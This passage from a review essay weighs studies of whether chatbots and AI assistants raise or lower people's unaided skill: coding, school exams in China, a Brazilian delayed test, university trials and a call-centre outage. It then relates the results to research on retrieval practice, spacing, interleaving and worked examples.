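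People who asked about concepts scored about as well as the control group and were no slower. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their code had the lowest scores and took the longest. The table is a weak basis for advice because nobody assigned participants to these patterns, and better programmers may ask better questions. The 86 percent figure also comes from only two people. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

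Shen and Tamkin first ran four pilot studies, and in the early ones they struggled to keep the control group from using AI. On the first recruitment website they used, 35 percent of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched websites and checked screen recordings to make sure the control group worked without AI. An online trial without such checks may partly compare AI users with other AI users, which would make the learning penalty look smaller than it is.

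The quiz came straight after the tasks. Everyone received the same $150 fee and was told to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged people to hand the work to the AI. A programmer who expected to use Trio in a job for the next year might have behaved differently. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, which write and run programs with little human involvement, but they did not test one.

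### Thirty months of school records in China

In both trials the researchers chose the tool and tested people the same day, whereas most students choose their own AI and use it at home for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China with more than a million inhabitants. The local education bureau supplied monthly closed-book exam results, homework scores and records of when students opened and submitted each weekend assignment online. A survey in June 2025 asked students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it by September 2022, but about 80 percent had by the time of the survey, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

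Students in this county were not randomly assigned to use AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in scores instead of levels, a method known as *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a group of students starts using a chatbot in March 2024. On a scale where 100 is the average score of students who have not yet adopted AI, this group scores 100 in February and 82 in September. Over the same months, students who never adopt AI go from 100 to 98. The first group fell by 18 and the second by 2, so the estimated effect of AI is −18 − (−2) = −16. They made this comparison separately for every starting month and averaged the results.

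Because the method compares changes in scores, it doesn't matter whether the adopters were stronger students to begin with. But it does assume that, without AI, adopters' scores would have moved in parallel with those of never-adopters. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved in parallel before adoption, and here they did. Adopters' exam scores were only about 0.2 percent higher than never-adopters' during that period.

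Six to ten months after they started using AI, students scored 18 percent higher on homework and 20 percent lower on the monthly exams than they otherwise would have. An average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. The drop in exam scores was small in the first month and took about half a year to reach its full size, perhaps because students needed time to learn how to get homework done with a general chatbot. Averaged over every month since adoption, the drop was 13 percent.

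The entrance exams matter much more to students. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, decides which high school they attend, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, decides their university. The headline losses of 24 percent on the Zhongkao and 18 percent on the Gaokao apply to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Across all users, the average loss was 7 percent on both exams. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the exams covering several years of material, much of which recent adopters had learned before they used AI. That explanation is reasonable, but few students had adopted AI by mid-2023, so the larger figures describe a small group of early users. The researchers also had only one or two entrance exams per student, so they could not check whether adopters' scores on those exams had followed the same trend as other students' scores before adoption.

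### Who lost most, and how they did their homework

Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5 percent on the monthly exams, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 percent. The average loss was largest in social sciences, at 27 percent, and smallest in Chinese, at 9 percent. In mathematics it was 22 percent. Younger students lost more than older ones. Boys lost more than girls, mainly because they used AI for more hours.

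The strongest third of students, ranked by their marks before AI, lost 24 percent, and the weakest third lost 16 percent. Trials of AI at work have often found that it narrows the gap between workers by helping the weaker ones most. The gap between students in this county also narrowed, but because the strongest students lost more.

Homework times indicate that students were outsourcing answers. Students without AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but after more than five months of AI use, 81 percent of users did. These fast users scored about as well on homework as the chatbots did on similar questions, but very low on exams. The other users took 50 to 65 minutes. They scored higher on homework than students without AI who took equally long, and about the same on exams.

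Strömberg and colleagues warn against reading the link between homework time and exam scores as cause and effect, so the link does not show that AI does no harm if students put in the same time. The slower users may have had stricter parents, or a better idea of how to learn with a chatbot. They are unlikely to have just been better students, since their marks before AI were close to the average.

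Lost homework time also seems too small to explain the whole drop in exam scores. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of their study time, yet their scores dropped by 20 percent. Practising from memory may teach far more per hour than other kinds of study. Students may also have outsourced weekday work that the records do not cover, or followed lessons less well because they had not done the exercises that led up to them. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

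### How far to trust the Chinese figures

Students reported from memory when they had started using each AI tool, in some cases almost three years later. Teachers asked them to look up when they had registered, but nobody knows how many did. Exam scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early, for example because a student registered before using the tool, would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did.

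The bigger worry is that students chose whether to use AI. Losing interest in school might lead a student both to start using a chatbot and to do badly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues looked for similar slumps among students who weren't using AI. Only five had a drop of more than 20 percent over six months, even though most students were still non-users in 2022 and 2023. Loss of interest can therefore hardly explain the whole effect, though it could explain a few points of it.

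The researchers also considered whether teachers had made exams easier as their classes got weaker. On countywide exams, which no single teacher set, the loss was about 23 percent, in line with the main result. Non-users' marks did not depend on how many classmates used AI.

One remaining concern is that the records separate AI users from non-users more cleanly than data on teenagers' habits usually do. Most users finished their homework faster than the fastest student without AI. Records from other counties would show whether this one is typical. Within the county, the penalty seems to be shrinking. The loss five months after adoption fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, possibly because students or their teachers had adapted.

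### One loss, several effect sizes

Strömberg and colleagues report that monthly exam scores fell by 20 percent, or 1.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 SD puts the average AI user below about 92 percent of non-users, which sounds much worse than a 20 percent drop. They add that the loss in SD terms is about half as large when measured the way most other studies measure it.

The figures differ because each is a drop in marks divided by a different standard deviation. A student's monthly score is an average over seven to nine subjects, so someone who is excellent at mathematics and poor at history ends up near the middle. Marks in a single subject are therefore about twice as spread out as the averages, and a drop of similar size is about half as many standard deviations.

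For the same reason, one should be cautious in comparing this study with the trial in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues correctly note that their losses are similar to the Turkish 17 percent in percentage terms, but the two results differ greatly when measured in standard deviations.

| Exam | Loss as a share of the average score | Spread (SD) as a share of the average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
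| China, monthly average of all subjects | 20% | about 14% | −1.4 |
| China, mathematics only | 22% | about 26% | −0.84 |
| Turkey, mathematics | 17% | about 86% | −0.19 |

The Turkish exam was hard enough that the average control student got only a third of the marks. The spread of scores was almost as large as the average, so a loss of 17 percent moved students only slightly down the ranking. The same 5.4 marks would have been a loss of 7 percent on an exam with an average of 80. The effect size in a single subject is the safest of these numbers for comparing studies, and by that measure the Chinese penalty in mathematics is more than four times the Turkish one. The Chinese students' months of use could explain part of that difference, since the Turkish students had the assistant for only a few hours.

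### Word problems with and without a supervisor

Records from an American learning platform point the same way as the Chinese ones. More than four million students a year use ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics program. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem on it. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving points on the screen, so there is little to copy. If students began using chatbots after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems.

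Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31 percent for high-school students and 9 percent for middle-school students. There was no detectable change in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI alone. On college mathematics placement tests, students also got faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but their speed did not change when a supervisor was present.

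The researchers then looked at whether students answered correctly. They used only randomly assigned questions, because most questions on these tests adapt to the student, which would distort a comparison. The odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent in supervised tests and rose by 85 percent in unsupervised tests.

Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, not the share of answers that are right. If 60 percent of answers are right, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A 25 percent fall in the odds brings them to 1.125, or 53 percent right, and an 85 percent rise brings them to about 2.8, or 74 percent right. Students starting from 60 percent would therefore lose 7 points under supervision and gain 14 without it.

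Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain why scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. The rise is hard to explain unless students used AI during the tests, but the fall could have a different cause. If students' reading had got worse since the pandemic, for example, they would do worse on word problems under supervision, while a chatbot would hide the weakness in unsupervised tests. Scores would then show the same pattern even if AI had harmed nobody's learning.

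Other details leave room for doubt. The supervised result comes from 6,698 answers, and the uncertainty range for the fall in the odds is 2 to 44 percent. The researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the learning records and placement tests cover different students. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill. The study gives stronger evidence about how students work than about how much less they know, although the supervised drop is in the direction you would expect from the Turkish trial.

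### A surprise test after 45 days

School records cover long periods, but people who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways the records don't capture. The two trials assigned people at random but ended after about an hour. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, by Barcaui, combined random assignment with a long delay before testing. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the other half could use course notes, books, library databases and ordinary web search, but no AI. About 45 days later, he invited them back without saying why and gave them a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

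The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent, an effect size of −0.68 (range −1.12 to −0.24). Students who reported already using AI frequently did no better or worse than the rest. The test was a surprise, which matters because revising for it could have hidden what students had forgotten over the preceding weeks.

Students with ChatGPT also reported much less preparation, 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in scores shrank from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, so time probably accounts for some of it. He takes the remaining gap as a sign that students with ChatGPT also worked less deeply in each hour. But the students estimated their hours afterward, and errors in those estimates would leave a gap even if time explained everything. Barcaui also reports a test statistic of 4.92 for the difference in study time, but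 it should be about 11 given his averages and spreads. Either figure would be highly significant, so the conclusion that the groups differed in study time stands, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the time analysis with care.

Of the 120 students, 35 did not return for the test. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, leaving 43 ChatGPT users and 42 others, which makes a serious bias less likely but does not rule it out. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI. Given what Shen and Tamkin saw in their pilots, some of those students may well have used it, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The test covered all the topics, but each student had presented only one, so some questions presumably concerned material that a student had heard about from classmates or not at all.

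Barcaui also draws a forgetting curve for each group, and the ChatGPT group's curve falls more steeply. He did not test the students on the first day, so he set both curves to start at 100 percent. The ChatGPT group may have forgotten faster, or it may have learned less during its three hours of preparation.

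## When ordinary AI help left people more skilled

Barcaui's students spent two weeks preparing a presentation, and those with ChatGPT knew less about the subject 45 days later. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States a similar task, learning about a new subject and writing it up. But these students knew more that day if they could use ChatGPT, and probably still did a week later.

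### Thirty-five minutes to learn a new subject

Each of the 211 students drew one of three topics that few of them knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. They had up to 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got the same short introductory text and could search the web. For each time slot, the researchers used two computer labs and drew lots to decide which one would also allow AI. The computers there had the ordinary version of ChatGPT open, running GPT-4o with no instructions to act as a tutor. Supervisors watched both rooms.

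Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, 205 of the students came back, not knowing there would be more tests. They answered ten questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, all without AI or notes. Only 5 percent had looked anything up in the meantime, and none had studied.

On the first test, students without AI got 56 percent of the questions right, and those with AI scored 7.2 points higher, an effect size of 0.28. A week later, the students without AI got 50 percent, and the AI group's lead was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), with an uncertainty range from about zero to 8 points. The tests were so short that each lead amounts to just under 0.4 of a question per student. The July 2026 version of the paper gave leads of 6.7 and 5.1 points, implying that 76 percent of the gain lasted, compared with 54 percent in the October revision. Because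 both versions describe the same experiment, the exact share deserves little weight.

Some of the first-day lead may have come from cheating. Students in the AI lab were about 10 points more likely to admit using forbidden help on the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 SD to 0.15, though excluding those whom supervisors caught cuts it only to 0.24. Nobody seems to have broken the rules in the second session, so the smaller lead a week later is the better measure of learning. On the other hand, about a third of the students in the AI lab never typed anything into the ChatGPT account but still count as part of the AI group. For those who did use it, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.41 SD on the first day and 0.30 a week later.

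The AI group also wrote better essays. Their first essays scored 0.34 SD higher, but a detection program flagged 22 percentage points more of their text as machine-written, so some of that gain came from ChatGPT's writing. In the second essays, which students wrote unaided, almost no text looked machine-written and the AI group still scored 0.24 SD higher, though this overall gain was just short of statistical significance. The clearest improvements were in the use of evidence (0.35 SD) and writing style (0.27 SD).

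### Asking for explanations and asking for an essay

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted students by how they had used ChatGPT. Some had it explain things, such as why the CRISPR enzyme might attach to the wrong spot. Others had it write the essay, and some did both. The table shows how much each group differed from the students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI | Unaided essay, a week later |
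|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Writing | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best essays but had no advantage on a test a week later. Those who asked for explanations handed in ordinary essays and were still ahead on that test. This fits the idea that explanations teach and ghostwriting does not, but the writing group had only seven students, too few to establish it. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and those seven had known more about their topic beforehand than the students who asked for explanations. When the researchers had an AI model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in the writing group. Students who used ChatGPT for both explanations and writing had the highest scores on both tests, even though it did some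 of their writing for them.

Contractor and Reyes also asked how students had divided their time. Nearly everyone used most of the 35 minutes, with or without AI. Students in the AI lab spent 5.3 percentage points less of that time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. For the average student, the shift is under two minutes, which seems too little to explain the gain. In one session, students without AI spent 44 percent of their time on reading and searching and improved on their starting score by about 1 SD. Even if reading and searching produced all of that improvement, spending about 10 percent more time on them would add only 0.1 SD. If the rest of the gain is real, ChatGPT must have helped students learn more per minute, presumably by explaining what they found unclear in the text.

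Students also had little to gain from finishing early, because they could not leave the lab until 50 minutes into the hour-long session. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that AI raises learning in ordinary coursework, where students decide how long to work and many use AI to save time.

### Reading a textbook with an AI beside it

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also fixed the study time. In a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin, 334 students read an excerpt from an introductory economics textbook and took a test on it. They then had 25 minutes to study a second excerpt. One group had only the text, another also had an AI tutor from the start, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. The tutor ran on GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages in the course material before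 answering. Afterwards, all the students answered 25 questions without the text or the tutor, earning 25 cents for each correct answer.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that students who read for ten minutes before using the tutor would do better than those who had it immediately. Students with the tutor gained 0.23 SD on average, but those with immediate access gained 0.34 SD and those who waited gained 0.13 SD. That difference was borderline significant. It is decent evidence against the prediction and weaker evidence that waiting does harm. The waiting group also had ten minutes less with the tutor, so the trial can't separate the effect of delaying access from the effect of shortening it.

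Students with immediate access to the tutor still read on their own, for almost six minutes on average before their first question. They asked about six questions in all, more of them towards the end. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues suggest that they had been saving up points of confusion that the others could clear up right away. Students thought people should read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor. The waiting group was more confident than its results justified.

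The gains were concentrated among students who had done badly on the first test and among those who said they rarely procrastinated or looked for distractions. The researchers call these comparisons only suggestive, because each splits a modest sample. They did not test anyone later, so the Berlin gains may have faded.

Small trials in medical education have found gains from ordinary chatbots too. Contractor and Reyes describe one by Kavadella and colleagues, in which dental students in Cyprus did an assignment on radiation biology with ChatGPT or with a conventional literature search. Seventy of them sat an unannounced exam, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.52 SD higher. In a trial by Gan and colleagues, 110 Chinese medical students reviewed orthopaedics for a week, and those with ChatGPT scored 0.40 SD higher than those with ordinary internet resources.

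### Coding and Esperanto lessons with no clear effect

Other trials of similar help found no statistically significant gain or loss. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, had German university students learn Python with or without ChatGPT. In two laboratory experiments, with 107 and 69 students, the ChatGPT groups scored 0.25 and 0.42 SD higher on an unaided coding test. Neither difference was significant, and with 69 students an effect must be nearly 0.5 SD to reach significance.

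Lehmann and colleagues distinguish students who have AI solve exercises, as a substitute for studying, from students who ask it for explanations, as a complement. According to Notes by Lex's *AI Meets the Classroom*, a reader's summary of the paper's first version, solutions impaired understanding of a topic and explanations improved it. However, students who asked for explanations did no better overall, probably because they got through fewer topics. Being able to copy and paste tripled requests for solutions and left requests for explanations unchanged, although this ability does not seem to have been randomly assigned. The larger experiment had accidentally blocked copying, which matters for interpreting the experiments.

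*Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), a Lund University working paper, reports a larger trial with 572 students at the University of Nottingham. The students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto, an invented language, and about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could browse the web, another could use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. On the unaided exam, the ChatGPT group scored 0.04 SD above the browsing group and the advised group scored 0.12 SD below it, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

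Students with AI attempted fewer practice questions than students without it but learned about as much. Those who pasted the questions into ChatGPT attempted more of them and did worse on the exam. Since the written advice reduced pasting without raising exam scores, pasting may be partly a habit of students who would have done badly anyway. Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from the version with written advice. They also pasted the least, which Franco and colleagues tentatively suggest explains the benefit.

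### What an outage shows

All these people were students in short experiments. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, by contrast studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by text chat for a business software company. An assistant built on an OpenAI model monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. On average, agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions.

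Agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with the assistant. The newest and weakest agents gained most, while the best got only slightly faster and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The newer agents might have learned faster, or they might have passed on good suggestions without learning anything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which from productivity figures alone, so they looked at what happened when the assistant broke down.

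An outage tests agents' own skill because it removes the AI during real work, at a time they neither chose nor prepared for. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, a software engineer ran a load test that crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30 to 40 percent to almost 100 percent. During an outage, an agent who had only been passing on suggestions would be as slow as before the assistant arrived, and one who had lost skill would be even slower.

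When outages cut off the assistant, agents who had had it for one month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had had it for three months finished chats faster than before. If agents were learning, their unaided speed should increase gradually like this. While the assistant was working, chats became 10 to 15 percent shorter almost at once. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month were faster during outages. Those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement, even after long access.

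Before the assistant, agents had a short weekly coaching session in which a manager looked at a few of their chats and often just told them to be quicker. The assistant suggested specific wording during the conversation, and the agent then saw how the customer reacted. The AI replaced rather poor teaching, and it would have been harder to improve on a good coach.

The outage estimates are noisy, and they imply that chats got 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages, a bigger drop than when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats in those hours were probably different, perhaps easier. Outages are also rare and don't happen at random. The records of single chats include how long each one took but not whether the agent solved the problem, and a short chat may have been rushed. Agents also get faster with ordinary experience, so the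 result depends on how well the statistical adjustment for months in the job removes that effect. Agents who followed the suggestions may just have been more eager to improve.

An outage also lasts minutes or hours, so it cannot show how much agents would remember after a month without the assistant. It doesn't show whether they could handle an entirely new kind of question, either.

Other workplace studies differ on who keeps the gains. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. In the call centre, novices benefited most while the assistant was on.

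### Why the results differ

The table sets these results beside the losses among pupils, programmers and business students.

| Setting | What the AI could do for the learner | Time with AI | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury essay | Explain the topic, write the essay | Up to 35 minutes | +0.28 SD that day, +0.21 after a week |
| Berlin textbook | Explain the text | 25 minutes | +0.34 SD |
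| Esperanto lesson | Answer the practice questions | About 20 minutes | +0.04 SD |
| Customer support | Suggest replies | Months | Faster chats in outages |
| Turkish mathematics | Solve the practice problems | Part of four class sessions | −0.19 SD |
| New Python library | Write the code | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 SD |
| Brazilian presentation | Prepare the content | Two weeks | −0.68 SD after 45 days |
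| Chinese homework | Do the homework | Months | −0.84 SD in mathematics |

The trials don't consistently show that AI helps people learn facts and ideas but hurts them when they practise a procedure. The Middlebury and Berlin tests fit that pattern, as do the Turkish exams. But the tests in Brazil and in Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers also asked about facts and concepts, and they found the two largest losses in any of the trials. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial by Huang and colleagues in which 187 dental students trained in operating technique with videos, and those who also had ChatGPT did 0.67 SD better on an unaided test of the skill. None of these studies randomly assigned people to learn either facts or a procedure.

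The results are somewhat easier to explain by which tasks the AI could take over. Students in Berlin had no exercise to hand in, so the tutor could only help them understand the text, whereas the assistant in Turkey could do exactly what the exam would test. Tsipursky proposes a similar contrast for the call centre, where an agent who revises a suggestion sees how the customer responds and then handles the next case, while a pupil who copies a solution skips the practice. He calls this a hypothesis, since no study has tested the candidate explanations against each other. The German coding trials and the Esperanto trial fit this hypothesis poorly, because students could have the AI do the exercises and did no worse on average.

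Students in Middlebury gained skill, those in Nottingham showed no change, and those in Turkey lost skill, although supervisors were present in all three places. Supervision during practice therefore cannot fully explain the results, though it may help by keeping people at their desks. I know of no trial among these that randomly assigned students to supervised or unsupervised practice.

What a reward is for may matter more than how large it is. The Turkish marks counted towards grades and the Chinese exams decided students' futures, yet both groups ended up less skilled. At Middlebury, each correct answer earned a ticket in a prize draw. Turkish students earned marks for practice problems that the assistant could solve for them, whereas most of the money in Berlin depended on answers that students had to give alone. Contractor and Reyes build a mathematical model on the same idea, in which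 a student hands the essay to AI when the AI's version is good enough and the student cares little about learning the subject. They leave the question of which incentives would make AI raise learning to future research.

**Ease of copying.** Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI, such as a tutor that withholds answers, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. Steering people towards explanations raised later unaided scores in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. The Nottingham advice was one of the two that did not raise scores. The way people use AI can therefore change what they learn. But these experiments mostly compare one way of using it with another, so a method that beats open chat may still be no better than studying without AI.

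The Chinese pupils' losses grew over their first half-year with AI, and the support agents' gains seem to have grown over three months. Longer use appears to strengthen whichever effect is already under way, although the two groups did different work and nobody assigned them to short or long use.

When AI makes a task quicker, some people stop early, as the Chinese pupils did with their homework and the Brazilian students apparently did with their presentations. At Middlebury and in Berlin, students had to stay, so the time they saved on writing or puzzling over the text was left for learning. Support agents who finished a chat sooner went on to the next customer, which gave them more practice. Lost study time can't explain every result, since the programmers with AI were not reliably faster and still scored much lower on the quiz. But it is the most obvious difference between Middlebury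 and Brazil, where students did much the same kind of work with the same chatbot. Researchers could test its effect by giving everyone ChatGPT and randomly choosing who may leave on finishing and who must keep studying until the hour is up.

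## Deciding which effort a learner should keep

The results for the support agents and the Turkish pupils suggest that the effect of AI on skill depends on which parts of a task it takes over. If so, a teacher has to decide which parts learners must keep doing. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from experiments on memory, movement and school mathematics that psychologists ran before chatbots existed.

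### Why easy practice can teach little

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994. *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) describes the theory behind it, in which every memory has two strengths. *Storage strength* is how well someone has learned a thing, and *retrieval strength* is how easily it comes to mind right now. The number of a parking space has high retrieval strength for an afternoon but hardly any storage strength. The streets of a town where someone lived as a child may have high storage strength but low retrieval strength.

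According to the theory, the more easily something comes to mind, the less storage strength a person gains by studying or recalling it again. Practice therefore helps most after some forgetting. Rereading a page right away feels productive because it goes smoothly, but it adds little because the material is still easy to recall.

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews experiments in which practice scores and lasting learning moved in opposite directions. In one, participants learned three arm movements, each of which meant knocking over small wooden barriers in a set order. One group practised each movement 18 times before starting the next, while another did the same number of repetitions in a jumbled order. The first group was faster during practice. Ten days later the jumbled group was faster, and it also did better on a movement that neither group had practised.

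In another experiment, some children practised throwing beanbags at a target 3 feet away, and others practised from 2 and 4 feet but never from 3. On a later test from 3 feet, the second group was more accurate. Poor practice scores can also hide learning. Rats that wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward made many errors. When food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food every day.

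None of these learners had any help, so a practice score can mislead even when the learner has earned every mark.

### Rereading and self-testing

In one of the clearest demonstrations, reported in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke gave 120 students at Washington University in St. Louis two passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each was about 260 words long and contained 30 ideas that could be scored. Students read each passage for seven minutes. They then spent seven more minutes rereading one passage, and seven minutes writing down whatever they could remember of the other, without the text or feedback. They took a final recall test five minutes, two days or a week later.

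In a second experiment, 180 other students each learned one passage over four periods. Some read it in all four, others read it in the first three and wrote what they remembered in the last, and the rest read it only in the first and wrote what they remembered in the other three.

| What students did | Ideas recalled after 5 minutes | After 2 days | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read, then reread | 81% | 54% | 42% |
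| Experiment 1: read, then recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: read in all four periods | 83% | not tested | 40% |
| Experiment 2: read in three, recalled in one | 78% | not tested | 56% |
| Experiment 2: read in one, recalled in three | 71% | not tested | 61% |

In both experiments, students who reread the material remembered more five minutes after practice than students who tested themselves. A week later, the students who reread remembered less, by 14 points in the first experiment and by up to 21 in the second. In the first experiment, students who tested themselves remembered about as much after a week as students who reread did after two days.

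The benefit of a test seems to come from recalling the material, not just from going over it once more. Students who reread saw the whole passage again, while those who tested themselves went back over only the 70 percent or so that they could recall. In the second experiment, students who only read got through the passage 14 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for those who tested themselves three times.

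Before leaving, students in the second experiment rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read averaged 4.8 and those who had tested themselves three times averaged 4.0, so the group that would remember least was the most confident. If a school let students choose their own method, many would probably reread.

The second experiment somewhat exaggerates the benefit of self-testing. Reading periods lasted five minutes and recall periods ten, so students who tested themselves three times spent 35 minutes on the passage, while those who only read spent 20. The first experiment gave both methods the same time, so its 14-point gap is the better estimate. The difference between students who tested themselves once and those who did so three times (56 and 61 percent) could be chance. The practice and final tests also took the same form, and students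 only had to repeat what a text said, which is a different skill from applying an idea to a new problem.

A student who asks a chatbot to summarise a chapter, and then to simplify the summary, is doing something close to rereading. If the student instead closes the chat, writes down the argument from memory and then asks the chatbot what is missing, they are using it to test themselves.

### Spreading practice out and mixing it up

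The evidence for self-testing is thinner in mathematics. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found only seven studies that compared testing with restudying, and the average effect of 0.18 SD was not clearly different from zero. *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice tests more widely. In exploratory analyses, tests seemed to help less when the material was complex or when the alternative was already an active form of learning.

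*Spacing*, which means spreading practice over several sessions, has firmer support. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which high-school students learned French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups did equally well immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their practice remembered more. In mathematics, Murray and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.28 SD across 27 studies. The benefit was larger when students learned a topic in isolation (0.43) than when spacing was part of a course (0.24). *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) also found a moderate benefit, from classroom studies with more than 3,000 learners.

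Mixing different kinds of problem, which researchers call *interleaving*, bears most directly on AI. A mathematics worksheet usually has problems of only one kind, so after the first one the pupil knows which method to use. On a mixed worksheet, the pupil has to work that out each time, as in an exam. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual shapes. Those who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during practice, but those who mixed the shapes solved more a week later.

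The largest benefit comes from a Florida trial, published as *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues, 2020). IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, funded the trial and summarises it in *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*. The researchers randomly assigned 54 grade 7 classes, with 787 pupils, to worksheets that held the same problems in a mostly mixed or a mostly grouped order. The pupils practised for about four months, completed a review assignment, and took an unannounced test a month later. Those with mixed worksheets scored 61 percent and the others 38 percent, an effect size of 0.83. Government reviewers rated the trial as meeting their standards without reservations because few classes or pupils dropped out.

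A wider trial is finding a much smaller effect. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary results from 813 pupils in eight school districts who practised on an online platform for a year. A researcher from the Florida trial helped design the final test. The mixed group was ahead by 0.18 SD, just short of statistical significance, and one more set of pupils has yet to be added. Nobody knows yet whether the gap between 0.83 and 0.18 comes from the platform, the range of schools or luck in the first trial. A teacher planning to mix problems should expect an effect nearer 0.18.

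Pupils who paste a problem into a chatbot miss practice in calculating and in deciding what kind of problem it is. The second loss is easy to overlook, but practising that decision seems to be part of why worksheets that mix problem types work for both volume problems and grade 7 algebra.

### When struggling does not help

Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable "during instruction and forever after". A difficulty helps only if it makes learners use the process they are trying to strengthen and if they know enough to handle it. Recalling a passage on a blank sheet is a good exercise for someone who remembers 70 percent of it, but it can't teach anything to someone who never understood it.

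This limit can apply early. John Sweller, an Australian psychologist, and Graham Cooper found in the 1980s that pupils learned school mathematics better by studying *worked examples*, which are problems with the full solution written out, than by solving problems. Sweller explained this with *cognitive load theory*, which starts from the small capacity of working memory, where people hold whatever they are thinking about. A beginner uses most of that capacity searching for the next move and has little left for noticing the method.

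Later research supports him on average. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues combined 55 experiments on mathematics and found that worked examples were moderately better than methods such as solving practice problems, according to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works. Learning and the Brain, a blog for teachers, reports that the average advantage was 0.48 standard deviations and that some studies found the other methods better.

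The worked-example findings complicate the view that chatbots do harm by giving solutions, because a chatbot's full solution is a worked example. The difference lies in what learners do with it. Pupils in a worked-example experiment can gain only understanding from the page. The Turkish pupils had to fill in an answer, and they could do that by copying the solution's last line. Their AI's solutions were also wrong about half the time. The two programmers who questioned the AI's code until they understood it had the highest average on the Trio quiz.

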